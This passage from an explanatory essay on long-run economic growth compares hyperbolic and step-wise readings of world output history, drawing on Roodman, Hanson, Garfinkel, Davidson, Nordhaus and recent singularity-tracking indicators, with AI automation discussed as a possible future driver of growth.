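3. For any values of s, B, δ and the strength of the shocks, the model gives the probability of each possible level of GWP at one date, given its level at the previous date. Roodman picks the values that make the 35 estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019 most probable.
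4. Starting from GWP in 2019, he calculates the probability of an explosion and its likely date.

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In his model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a less technical account, gives a 95% range of 16 years either side of that median. The model's probability that output never becomes infinite is about 10^−69.

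He had hoped that random shocks would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. The chance of avoiding it is so small because, in this model, an economy either explodes or dwindles towards zero. The explosion would be avoided only if a series of shocks shrank world output to roughly a millionth of its present level, where losses outweigh growth. The equation does not allow for a lasting slowdown, such as the one that followed the fall in birth rates. The figure of 10^−69 is therefore the probability of an almost total collapse if the equation is right, and does not measure the chance that the equation is wrong.

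The date is less certain than its margin of error suggests. Using annual figures after 1950 instead of one per decade moves the median to 2073. Varying the ancient estimates within their likely errors has a smaller effect, giving dates from 2043 to 2050. Using De Long's series, which ends in 2000, Roodman got a median of 2022, which has already passed.

He also fitted the model to other series.

| Series, from 10,000 BCE to 2019 | B | Standard error | Median year of explosion |
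|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2047 |
| World population | 0.56 | 0.07 | 2175 |
| World output per person | 1.70 | 0.34 | 2028 |
| Output per person in France | 0.95 | 0.26 | 2065 |

For population, B is about half of Kremer's estimate, and the expected explosion is more than a century later than for output. The data include the recent fall in population growth, which probably explains much of the delay. The two fits for output per person are poor. Starting from conditions in 10,000 BCE, they put the median explosion before 6600 BCE. A one-variable model can't easily describe thousands of years of subsistence income followed by a sudden rise.

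### How well earlier data predicted later growth

In simulations that start in 10,000 BCE, actual gross world product stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This is a weaker test than it appears, because Roodman had already fitted the model to the whole record. For a stricter test, he took each date from 1600 onwards, fitted the model only to earlier data and simulated the next step.

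Growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than this method predicted. Gross world product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecast based on data up to 1700, so only about one in twenty simulated histories grew as much. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though each forecast incorporated the growth before it. Since 1960, output has been on the low side of the forecasts.

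High and low results come in runs, whereas they would be scattered at random if the model were right. A formal test also rejects the hypothesis that the preferred fit's errors are independent. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than history implied.

The recent errors matter most for the forecast. At the size of the world economy in 2019, the fitted equation implies growth of about 7% a year, but GWP had grown by only about 3.7% a year since 2000. If we keep B at 0.55 and start from the observed rate, the formula 1/(B·g0) moves the explosion from 2047 to about 2068. Even the later date assumes that growth starts accelerating again immediately.

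### Why growth accelerated although ideas got harder to find

Growth can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if the resources for research increase fast enough. Roodman illustrates the basic feedback with an economy that starts with one unit of each input, including technology. Output equals technology multiplied by the quantity of the other inputs, which is the same for each, so the economy first produces one unit. In each generation, every input increases by the previous generation's output.

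The table also includes a second version, in which a unit of research spending adds only 1/A to technology, so β is 2. By the third generation, each unit adds a quarter as much as in the first.

| Generation | Output, Roodman's example | Increase | Output when ideas get harder to find | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 4-fold | 4 | 4-fold |
| 2 | 36 | 9-fold | 24 | 6-fold |
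| 3 | 1,764 | 49-fold | 300 | 12.5-fold |

Growth still accelerates in the second version, though more slowly. Research spending rises from 1 to 4 to 24, which more than makes up for the declining return on each unit.

In the farming economy, B = λ − ρβ, so how much harder ideas can become before the acceleration stops depends on land's share of income. If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, the estimate for the modern United States, then a land share of one third puts B just below zero, and population growth does not accelerate. With a land share of one tenth, Kremer's example for an economy that also uses capital, B is about 0.7. Either fixed land was a fairly weak constraint over the long run, or ideas were easier to find in the past than they are now.

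Roodman's results point to easier ideas. When all the other inputs can grow with output, his model implies approximately

β = 1 − 2B + 1/(2B)

A B of 0.55 corresponds to a β of about 0.8. When he adapted Bloom and colleagues' US data to his model, which measures research by spending instead of the number of researchers, he got a β of 4.0. That gives a B of only about 0.15. Growth starting at 3.7% a year would still accelerate, but output would take about 180 years to become infinite. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with a Type II explosion, but not with one as early as 2047.

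### A sign of instability

Roodman takes the result as evidence that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests, though he does not expect infinite output. The usual models produce steady growth because economists assume that some inputs, such as labour and technology, grow at a constant rate regardless of output. When he lets output affect every input, steady growth almost never occurs.

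Small differences in starting conditions can then have enormous effects. In one pair of simulations, two Stone Age economies begin with the same population, but the first has 0.03117 units each of technology, capital and skills, and the second has 0.03107. The first stays almost unchanged for a long time and then explodes, while the second shrinks away.

The instability can also turn growth into collapse. In another simulation, Roodman adds natural resources that renew slowly and that production uses up. Output takes off as before, but the boom destroys the resources and output falls to zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, since people would probably change their behaviour as resources ran short. The simulation still shows that a model can reproduce the long acceleration without predicting infinite output.

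He therefore reads 2047 as a warning that growth could change dramatically in either direction. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another economic explosion, and that environmental damage or an AI disaster could cause a collapse.

His argument for instability is strongest when every important input responds to output. Population no longer responds as it did for most of the record, so steady growth remains possible as long as production and research need people. If machines could replace people in both, the feedback behind the long acceleration could return, with machines multiplying much faster than people ever did.

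## The same record read as a few separate accelerations

In a rival reading, the growth rate jumped twice, once when people took up farming and again when they industrialised, and stayed roughly constant within each era. If this reading is right, history contains no explosion of either type. The two readings differ most over the thousands of years between the jumps, for which there are almost no reliable figures.

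### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, modelled world output since 2 million BCE as several economies added together:

x(t) = c1·e^(g1·t) + c2·e^(g2·t) + …

Each term grows at its own constant rate, and the total grows at the average of these rates, weighted by each term's share of output. A fast-growing term can have little effect on the total for a long time because its share is tiny. Once it makes up most of output, total growth rises to that term's rate and stays there.

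Hanson fitted two versions to 54 estimates of world output, most of them De Long's. The first adds four terms, and the second combines three using a formula that lets each switch be sudden or gradual.

| Era | Doubling time, first version | Became the largest term | Doubling time, second version | Became the largest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
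| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In a simple sum of exponentials, a new term takes a little over six of its doubling times to grow from 10% to 90% of output. An industrial economy that doubled every 15 years would have taken over from farming in about 97 years, too fast to match the data. The first version therefore needs an extra term with a 58-year doubling time, which Hanson found hard to interpret.

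The second version combines an old economy x and a new one y as

(x^r + y^r)^(1/r)

When r is 1, this is the simple sum. A larger r makes the switch more abrupt, and an r close to zero makes it very slow. Hanson estimated r at 2.4 for farming, perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. He estimated it at 0.094 for industry, which helped farming and drew workers from it. In this version, the world was only halfway through the industrial switch in 2020. That implies growth of 5% to 6% that year, well above the average GWP growth of about 3.7% since 2000.

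Both versions fit the data better than a hyperbola. Their average errors are 1.8% and 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, in which output became infinite in 2004. But each version has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three, so a closer fit is expected. Hanson also ran a harder test, using only data up to 1900. The first version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and the second predicted 22-fold growth. Output actually grew 37-fold. The industrial era had already begun by 1900, so the test provides little evidence about whether either version could predict a new era.

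Roodman objects that the model makes growth depend on the date instead of the state of the economy. Taken literally, it implies that every later revolution was already under way 2 million years ago. In the year 900, an industrial economy that doubled every 15 years would have produced less than a billionth of what one person needs to live. Hanson's own explanation, which is more plausible, suggests that a new way of growing becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, or that a larger economy has more chances to discover one. Either way, growth depends on size, as in the hyperbolic reading.

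### From steps to a singularity

In Hanson's second version, farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If the next speed-up is similar, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The first version fits almost as well but gives a much wider range of doubling times, from less than three weeks to four years. Estimates of when the new era might begin run from dates that have already passed to 2162, depending on the version and on which past era is used as the pattern.

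Hanson repeated the forecast in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Output doubled about nine times in the hunting era, seven times in the farming era and ten times so far in the industrial era, so by this count the next era is overdue. He wrote that growth could become 60 to 250 times as fast, with output doubling in a week to a month instead of 15 years. But dividing 15 years by those multiples gives three weeks to three months. His range of a week to a month fits only with the 6.3-year doubling time in his earlier paper.

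Output that doubled every two weeks forever would still be a step increase. A Type II explosion would require an endless series of new eras. Suppose each era lasts for ten doublings, the current doubling time is 15 years, and growth in each new era is 100 times as fast as in the last. The lengths of the eras then add up to

150 + 1.5 + 0.015 + … = 150/(1 − 1/100) = 151.5 years

Output grows about a thousandfold in every era, and infinitely many eras fit into 151.5 years, so output becomes infinite within that time. If the growth rate only doubled from one era to the next, the eras would take 300 years in total. The speed-ups have to keep compounding for the total time to stay finite. If growth rates in later eras were only two, three and four times today's rate, and so on, the total time would have no limit, and the result would be a Type I explosion.

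Over several eras, growth that is constant within each era but faster in the next looks much like a hyperbolic curve. In Hanson's second version, output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting era, and then the growth rate doubled 7.9 times. In the farming era, output doubled 7.6 times, and then the growth rate doubled 7.2 times. Dividing the growth-rate doublings by the output doublings gives an average B of about 0.9. Hanson thought an infinite series of eras unreasonable and expected growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next jump.

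### How scholars estimated ancient populations

Figures for world output before 1800 are mostly population figures, because incomes were close to subsistence. Most of the population figures go back to one book, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Newberry's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* traces Kremer's series, the widely used HYDE database and much of Maddison's series to the atlas. Agreement between these sources is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

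The economic historian Timothy Guinnane examined how McEvedy and Jones made their estimates. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, identifies four overlapping methods:

- They worked backwards from the earliest census, usually without the records of births and deaths that this requires.
- They assumed that population grew at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages.
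- They gave the same growth rate to places they considered similar. For 35% of countries, the figure for growth between the years 1 and 1000 is identical.
- They judged how many people a particular kind of economy could support.

Some of the atlas's early figures are based on little evidence. It gives Burma's population from 400 BCE, but the sources it lists are a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards. Maddison later changed only 23% of the atlas's figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500.

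McEvedy and Jones were open about these weaknesses. Their world total for year 1 is about 100 million below their total for the year 1000, and they defended it partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they expected. A test for constant growth that uses these figures therefore partly tests their assumptions.

Whether population growth appears to accelerate before 1500 depends heavily on the estimate for year 1. In Kremer's data, growth averaged 0.037% a year between 10,000 BCE and year 1 and 0.061% from then until 1500, which looks like acceleration. If the true population in year 1 was 231 million, 36% above Kremer's figure of 170 million, the two rates are equal. If it was 50% above Kremer's figure, growth slowed down.

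### What remains without the doubtful figures

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) is the fullest critique of the hyperbolic reading. Garfinkel tested the claim that, from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book.

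Garfinkel first took the population data at face value and estimated B from 10,000 BCE onwards, adding one later date at a time. B was not significantly above zero until about 1750, and it was significantly below 1. With data up to 1700, the range for B was roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

The estimates in the data are unevenly spaced, so he also gave longer intervals more weight. B was then significantly above zero for most of the period, but this depended mainly on one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. When he left that interval out, B was not significantly above zero until about the Industrial Revolution. From 5000 BCE to shortly before industrialisation, a constant growth rate fitted better than a hyperbola with B equal to 1.

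The strong results in earlier work come from data that include industrialisation, and Garfinkel points out that such data can't distinguish between the two readings. If population had been constant before 1700 and had then grown by a steady 2% a year, the same regression would still find a positive B, because it detects the undisputed fact that growth is faster now than it used to be.

He then looked at archaeological evidence. Researchers count radiocarbon-dated remains, such as charcoal and bones, assuming that more people leave more remains. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compared this measure with the proportion of young skeletons in cemeteries, which reflects birth rates. Both showed faster growth after farming arrived. Many regional records that Garfinkel examined show a short burst followed by stagnation or decline. The pattern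 is similar in the central Mediterranean, where, according to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, activity rose from about 8,100 years ago to a peak 600 years later, then declined for about a thousand years.

Older remains are more likely to have disappeared, so radiocarbon counts make past growth look faster than it was. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* notes that correcting for this lowers long-run growth estimates. Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that the counts are useless for choosing between the two readings.

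He concluded that the data favour neither reading, and he leaned towards a one-time transition for other reasons. Most economic historians describe the Industrial Revolution as a break with the past. The revolution also began in Britain, although China had around 30 times as many people. Before coal, almost all energy came from plants that people ate, burned or fed to animals, which limited how much each person could produce. Much of the earlier growth came from new crops and newly cleared land, whereas in Kremer's theory it came from a growing number of inventions.

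### Rejecting B = 1 and rejecting any positive B

In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Roodman objected that it mostly tested whether B = 1, meaning that the growth rate rises in proportion to the economy's size. Any B above zero eventually leads to infinite output, and Roodman's own estimate is about 0.55. Garfinkel called this a "completely valid criticism".

Between 5000 BCE and 1750, world population rose 144-fold. The growth rate should also have risen 144-fold if B were 1, but only 12-fold if B were 0.5 and 4.4-fold if B were 0.3. In Kremer's data it rose about 13-fold, though the earliest growth rate comes from the figures that Garfinkel distrusts most. Garfinkel's range for B, −0.2 to 0.5, excludes 1 but includes both a constant growth rate and a fairly strong acceleration, so the early data do not show whether B is zero or positive.

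Roodman also argued that one can't say which curve fits better without specifying what the errors should look like, because any curve fits any history if the errors can take any form. Garfinkel's regression treats each departure from the curve as independent of the others, whereas in Roodman's model a shock changes all later growth. Garfinkel accepted this point too, but doubted that better statistics could make up for such poor data.

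Roodman and Garfinkel came closer to agreement on the main question. Output grew faster in the early nineteenth century than Roodman's model predicted, so he accepted that accelerations may come in episodes, but he denied that this makes another one much less likely. Garfinkel thought it lowers the odds somewhat, but judging only by the two past jumps, he put the chance of at least one more above 50%. Open Philanthropy gives a similar argument for assigning some probability to explosive growth without trusting any particular model of the past.

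The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who also commented on the essay, defended the hyperbolic reading as simpler. He argued that a model with three separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so it should have to fit much better to be preferred. He also thought this model fits badly after 1500, when growth rose over several centuries instead of jumping once. Garfinkel answered that a transition can take several centuries, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population an unusual boost at the start of this one.

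Christiano regarded Britain's lead over China as noise. In Roodman's simulations, which start in 10,000 BCE, growth takes off before year 1 in about a quarter of cases, so a delay of a few centuries in one region means little. This is a fair defence, but if random events can move an industrial revolution by a thousand years, the history of any one country can hardly count against the theory.

### Models with farming and industry

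Economists have built many models in which an economy can produce in two ways and eventually moves from one to the other. These models show how steady progress can cause a sudden change in growth.

Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's 2002 model has a traditional technology that needs land and a modern one that does not. In a simplified version, farming incomes stay at subsistence because population grows whenever they rise. Suppose an industrial worker could at first produce only a tenth of a subsistence income, and this output rises by 0.5% a year. For about 460 years, nobody would work in industry. After that, industry would pay better than farming, and income per person would start to grow by 0.5% a year. Technology improves at a constant rate throughout, so a curve fitted to the first 450 years of income data would not predict the change.

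Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 model adds parents' decisions about family size and education. A larger population speeds up technological change, which makes education more valuable. Parents eventually have fewer children and educate them better, which speeds up technological change again. Roodman considers this perhaps the most comprehensive model of the group, because it can explain stagnation, the Industrial Revolution and the later fall in birth rates.

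Charles Jones's 2001 model goes furthest in matching actual data, starting in 25,000 BCE. It includes the feedback between people and ideas and also lets institutions change. In his simulations, the share of output that goes to inventors is arguably the most important factor in the transition to modern growth.

The last two models combine the rival readings. Growth depends on population, as in Kremer's theory, but that relationship changes over time. None of the three models shows whether another jump is possible, because the economist decides in advance which methods of production exist. Roodman also knows of no simple set of equations that produces repeated jumps from the state of the economy alone.

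### English productivity since 1250

England has unusually good records of wages and population, which allow economists to estimate productivity without relying on the atlas. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, start from a simple relationship. When land is fixed, more workers mean lower wages unless productivity rises. If ρ is land's share of income, then

growth of productivity = (growth of wages) + ρ·(growth of population)

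If ρ were one half, for example, a plague that killed half the population would raise wages by 41% without any improvement in technology. The paper estimates ρ from the Black Death and from a full model of how population responds to income.

Between 1300 and 1450, England's population halved and wages rose. Population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels, so productivity had hardly changed. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1590, then grew by about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. They attribute much of the faster output growth during the Industrial Revolution to the falling importance of land, as steam power replaced energy from plants.

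These results look more like a break than a smooth acceleration. If land earned a third of income, world population growth between 1000 and 1500 implies that ideas improved by about 0.3% a decade. World population rose by about 70% between 1500 and 1750, so with B at 1 the rate of improvement should have risen to about 0.5% a decade, but in England it reached 2%.

English productivity is an imperfect guide to the world's stock of ideas, because England could borrow ideas from elsewhere and its productivity could therefore rise faster than that stock. The estimate of zero growth before 1600 is also not precise enough to exclude the very slow progress that Kremer's data imply for 1200 to 1500, as Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge. The English evidence is stronger for an acceleration after 1600 than for constant growth before it.

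Their results also weaken the link between population and technology. After a plague, the English population took more than a century to make up half of its loss. Incomes could therefore stay well above subsistence for generations, and population could lag far behind changes in productivity. Even perfect population figures would show only roughly when technology improved.

### Evidence that could decide between the readings

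More curve-fitting probably won't settle the matter, because too many curves fit the record. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, divides the record into three separate hyperbolic episodes. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by constant increments, whose size changes from one period to the next. The percentage growth rate then falls within each period and jumps at the start of the next.

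The most useful evidence would come from the farming era. The hyperbolic reading predicts that the growth rate rose with population between about 5000 BCE and 1500, by a factor of nine if B is 0.5, while the step reading predicts no lasting rise. Distinguishing them would require independent population estimates for several dates, based on neither the atlas nor an assumed growth curve. Their errors would have to be well below 36%, which is enough to remove the acceleration around year 1. Radiocarbon records from many regions might provide such estimates if researchers could reliably correct for lost remains and changes in how people lived.

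Productivity estimates like those for England would also help, especially for China, where the population was much larger. If Chinese productivity stayed flat for centuries while the population grew, that would count against the idea that more people reliably produce faster progress. If it rose slowly and then faster as the population grew, long before contact with industrial Europe, that would give the hyperbolic reading the support from early data that it now lacks.

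## Steady growth since the nineteenth century and tests for a new acceleration

Good figures for the farming era may never exist, but the record since the nineteenth century is much better, and it is hard to reconcile with any theory of accelerating growth. Jones notes that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that time, and US research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, but none of this produced a lasting rise in the growth rate.

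### How much acceleration the record allows

The United States is a useful case because it has been at or near the technological frontier throughout. Poorer countries can grow faster for a while by copying technology, as Japan did until it caught up, so their growth is a weaker measure of how fast ideas improve.

At 2% a year, income rises about twentyfold in 150 years. If US income per person had instead followed the one-variable equation, starting from 2% growth in 1870, income would have become infinite in 1970 with B at 0.5. With B at only 0.1, growth would have reached 2.9% by 2020. Growth actually stayed near 2%, so B must have been very close to zero for the US over this period.

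Growth in total US output has slowed. Roodman puts growth in US income per person since 1820 at 1.7% a year, while population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If income per person grew at its average rate in both decades, output growth fell from about 4.6% a year to 2.4%.

World economic growth peaked in the middle of the twentieth century. Angus Maddison estimated that GWP grew by about 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973 and by about 3% a year over the next 25 years. It has grown by about 3.7% a year since 2000, helped by rapid catch-up growth in China and India.

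The period of steady growth since 1870 is too long to dismiss as a brief pause when measured in doublings of output. Doublings are a better measure than years because, under the hyperbolic reading, growth depends on the size of the economy. US output has doubled about seven times since 1870, while world output has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BCE. In years, the steady period is a much smaller share, about a century and a half of the 12,000 years since farming began.

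### The end of the feedback between output and people

The main explanation, set out in Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, is that extra output stopped increasing the population. Until about 1880, more output led to more people, and so to more ideas. Then birth rates in the industrial countries began to fall as incomes rose, and extra output made people richer and better educated instead.

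Capital still grew with output, but it could not replace people in the feedback loop. With β at about 3, machines did far too little of the production and research for the loop strength, γ, to reach 1.

This account explains why equations that fit the earlier record predict too much growth afterwards. Roodman's model overestimates world output since 1960 and income at the frontier since 1900. Davidson argues that these errors don't count against the model's explanation of earlier history, because the model assumes that population responds to output, which stopped being true. The argument is reasonable, but he made it after seeing the data, so the model's good fit to the earlier record only modestly supports its explanation.

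World population growth kept rising until 1963, long after birth rates had begun to fall in rich countries. If inventors everywhere contributed equally to a common stock of ideas, economic growth at the frontier should have kept accelerating until then. The account fits this timing only if most research took place in the countries where birth rates had already fallen, which is plausible for most of that period.

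### Why growth has not slowed

Falling birth rates can explain why growth stopped accelerating, but not why it stayed near 2%. If ideas get harder to find and the population grows more slowly, growth should decline.

Perhaps research effort happened to rise fast enough to compensate. In the United States it has grown by 4.3% a year since the 1930s, much faster than the population, because a growing share of workers went into research. With β at 3.1, ideas would then improve by about 1.4% a year, and income per person would grow by 2.1% a year once capital had caught up. If research effort grew only as fast as the US population did in the 2010s, income growth would eventually fall to about 0.3% a year.

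Bloom and colleagues estimated β from the same data, so the match with 2% does not test this explanation. The match does show how unusual the last century may have been. The share of people who do research can't rise forever, and the UN expects population growth to keep slowing. Davidson thinks this family of models, called semi-endogenous, is about 75% likely to explain recent growth. These models imply that growth will slow this century unless something replaces human researchers.

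Another view is that steady growth is the normal state of a modern economy. Forecasters often build this view in by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate, without explaining why it does. Economists who have tried to derive the constant rate usually find that some exponent must take exactly the right value. In 2007 Jakub Growiec proved that steady growth requires such a condition in a wide class of growth models. An economic force could still maintain the condition, and Pietro Peretto proposed such a force in 2020. In his model, research has increasing returns, which would normally make growth accelerate. But faster growth attracts new firms, which spread research over more products until growth returns to its constant rate.

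Davidson finds two implications of Peretto's model hard to believe. The number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, although many markets have become more concentrated. And if a government banned new firms, output would become infinite in finite time. He still treats the model as a small reason to expect steady growth, because other forces might have a similar effect.

Jones and Tonetti's accounting suggests yet another reason for steadiness, that automation has kept raising output while weak links limited the gains.

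Roodman thinks steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration, and that economists are wrong to believe the opposite. The feedback between output and ideas easily explains acceleration, but no equally simple theory explains two centuries of nearly constant growth at the frontier. He therefore can't rule out that the steady period is a temporary departure from accelerating growth, or a stage on the way to slower growth.

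This is a good reason not to treat 2% as a law of nature. It is a weaker reason to expect acceleration, because a theory can be simple and still leave out whatever has kept growth steady. Roodman's best candidate source of steady growth is population growth, which has a basis in biology. But US population growth fell by three quarters while income growth hardly changed.

### What each explanation predicts about machine researchers

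The explanations all fit the same 150 years, but they differ about the future.

| Why growth has been steady | If people keep doing the research | If machines replace researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Output no longer creates more people, and rising research effort has offset harder ideas | Growth slows with population growth | The old feedback returns, with a Type II explosion if γ is above 1 |
| Technology improves at its own constant rate | Growth stays near 2% | No change, though fully automating goods production would cause a Type I explosion |
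| New firms absorb any extra research effort | Growth stays near 2% | More products, and little or no acceleration while enough firms keep entering |
| Weak links offset the gains from automation | Growth stays fairly steady while automation continues | Growth rises slowly until machines can do nearly all the essential tasks |

The first explanation makes both extremes more likely. Davidson concludes that stagnation and explosive growth are each plausible this century. The experts in the most comprehensive growth survey he found expected neither. All of them were at least 90% confident that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, and their mean forecast was 2.1%. But the survey gave them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and had no questions about advanced AI. They also rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

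### Nordhaus's model of a singularity

Nordhaus looked for signs that should come before an acceleration instead of extrapolating total growth. He circulated his paper in 2015, revised it in January 2017, and published a journal version in 2021. The figures here are from the 2017 revision.

His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", which stands for computers, software and similar equipment. The number of workers is constant. Capital improves by 10% a year, and people save a constant share of output. If α is capital's current share of income, then

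growth of Y = α·(10% + growth of K)

When ε is below 1, α falls towards zero and growth fades to nothing. When ε is 1, α and long-run growth are both constant. Nordhaus sets ε to 1.25, so α rises towards 100%. The economy then behaves like one in which machines do all the work and keep improving, which leads to a Type I explosion.

Capital's share, α, rises slowly at first. In this kind of model, α/(1−α) is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power (ε−1)/ε, which is 0.2 when ε is 1.25. For capital's share to rise from one third to 80%, α/(1−α) has to increase eightfold, which requires effective capital per worker to grow by a factor of 8⁵, or about 33,000. If ε were 2, a 64-fold increase would be enough.

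In Nordhaus's simulation, growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wage growth also accelerates, reaching 200% a year by year 80, even though workers receive a vanishing share of income. He counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity, and the simulated economy reaches that rate when capital's share passes about 80%.

### Six tests on US data

Nordhaus first checked whether consumers were moving their spending towards the goods whose productivity rises fastest. Such a shift would speed up growth, though it could not cause a singularity by itself. He compared prices and spending for up to 90 kinds of consumer goods and services since 1929. On average, those with falling relative prices received a slightly smaller share of spending. The effect slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

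He then ran six tests of production.

| What the model predicts | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ε between capital and labour is above 1 | Estimates from 0.5 to 1.3, depending on method and period | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990, and close to 0.5 since 2000 | Positive, with 80% reached around 2100 |
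| Capital grows faster than output, by a widening margin | Capital fell relative to output by 0.2% to 1.2% a year | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% of private capital in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Productivity accelerates in industries that use information technology | No general acceleration between 1987–2000 and 2000–14 | Negative |

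Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was at least about a century away.

The first test is ambiguous. Since 1965, capital per worker and capital's share of income have both risen, which implies an ε of about 1.2 if technology has favoured neither input, but about 0.8 if it has steadily favoured one of them. The data can't show which assumption is right, and the entire model depends on the answer.

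The third test looks more favourable to a singularity when compared with the model's predictions for its early years. If capital starts with a third of income, its quantity grows by 5% a year and ε is 1.25, its share should at first rise by about 0.7 percentage points a year, not far above the rate since 2000. But Nordhaus warns that nobody understands the recent rise well, and that housing and measurement errors may account for much of it.

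The fourth test is flawed because, in the model, capital grows faster than output only if better machines count as more capital. If capital is measured in units not adjusted for quality, it eventually grows more slowly than output because each machine produces more. A falling ratio of capital to output is therefore not clear evidence against a singularity.

The sixth test deals with the objection that official figures miss much of the progress in computing. If computers improve faster than the figures show, the airlines and factories that use them should seem to produce more from the same inputs. Nordhaus found exceptional productivity growth only in computer and electronics manufacturing, where it averaged 7.6% a year between 1987 and 2014. Even there, growth slowed from 11.0% a year before 2000 to 4.5% afterwards.

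This test leaves out technology that people buy for themselves, which makes up about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus calculates that failing to count 10 percentage points of yearly improvement in these products would lower measured productivity growth by 0.025 points, but the correct figure is 0.25 points (2.5% of 10). That is a quarter of the productivity growth he measured for 2000 to 2014, but still far too small to hide a singularity.

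### What the tests could miss

Robin Hanson responded in the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*. He emphasised that four of the six predictions had failed and the other two implied a wait of a century or more. He added that this is far from the only possible model of a singularity. He praised the paper as a standard for later work and asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fits the data better.

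Later models show why other versions of the singularity remain possible even if Nordhaus's fails. In *Data-Driven Automation*, output becomes infinite in finite time even if ε between tasks is below 1, and machines learn from data instead of improving at a fixed outside rate. More capital produces more data and better data makes capital more productive, but neither effect could sustain the explosion alone. In one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, output also becomes infinite with ε below 1, while capital's share of income ends at only about 36%. Nordhaus's first and third tests would not detect that explosion in advance.

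A sudden acceleration is even harder to detect. Nordhaus gives an example of how the last step in automation can differ from the earlier ones. Reducing an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but replacing the last pilot removes the need for pilots altogether. If machines crossed this threshold in many jobs within a few years, past trends would no longer hold, and Nordhaus's dates for the two positive tests, which he extrapolated from those trends, would be unreliable.

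This objection limits what Nordhaus's tests can prove, but it also weakens the case for a singularity. If growth data show no sign of an explosion until it begins, they can't support a prediction that one is near. Some signs would probably appear earlier, because firms would have to build computers, robots and power stations before output could grow very fast. But they might appear only a few years in advance, rather than the decades his model implies.

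A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that the paper relies on fairly little short-term data and on strong assumptions about technology. They still took slow productivity growth as evidence against an early acceleration. Because periods of slow growth tend to persist, they thought an acceleration might come 20 to 40 years later than Roodman forecast.

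### The tests in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates Nordhaus's approach every month. It keeps three of his tests and adds measures such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve. It drops the ratio of capital to output because the direction of the effect is unclear, and two other tests because they are hard to measure regularly.

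The lab estimates how much each measure normally varies, using data up to 2019. It then compares the latest year with a range centred on the measure's 2010 level. A result above the 80th percentile is mild evidence of a transformation, and one above the 95th is strong evidence. On 1 July 2026 the results were:

- strong evidence from capital's share of income, and from software and research as a share of business capital;
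- mild evidence from real interest rates, electricity generation, the information-processing share of equipment, and software's share of software and research capital;
- neutral evidence from the other six, including output growth and both measures of productivity growth.

Six of the twelve measures pass the 80th percentile, more than the two or three expected by chance if the measures were independent. But several measure nearly the same thing, and the method counts the continuation of an existing trend as evidence. The second problem affects both of the strong results, because capital's share and the share of software and research had been rising long before recent advances in AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. In an earlier version of the lab's page, Trammell wrote that there was still little sign of rapid automation in the macroeconomic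 data.

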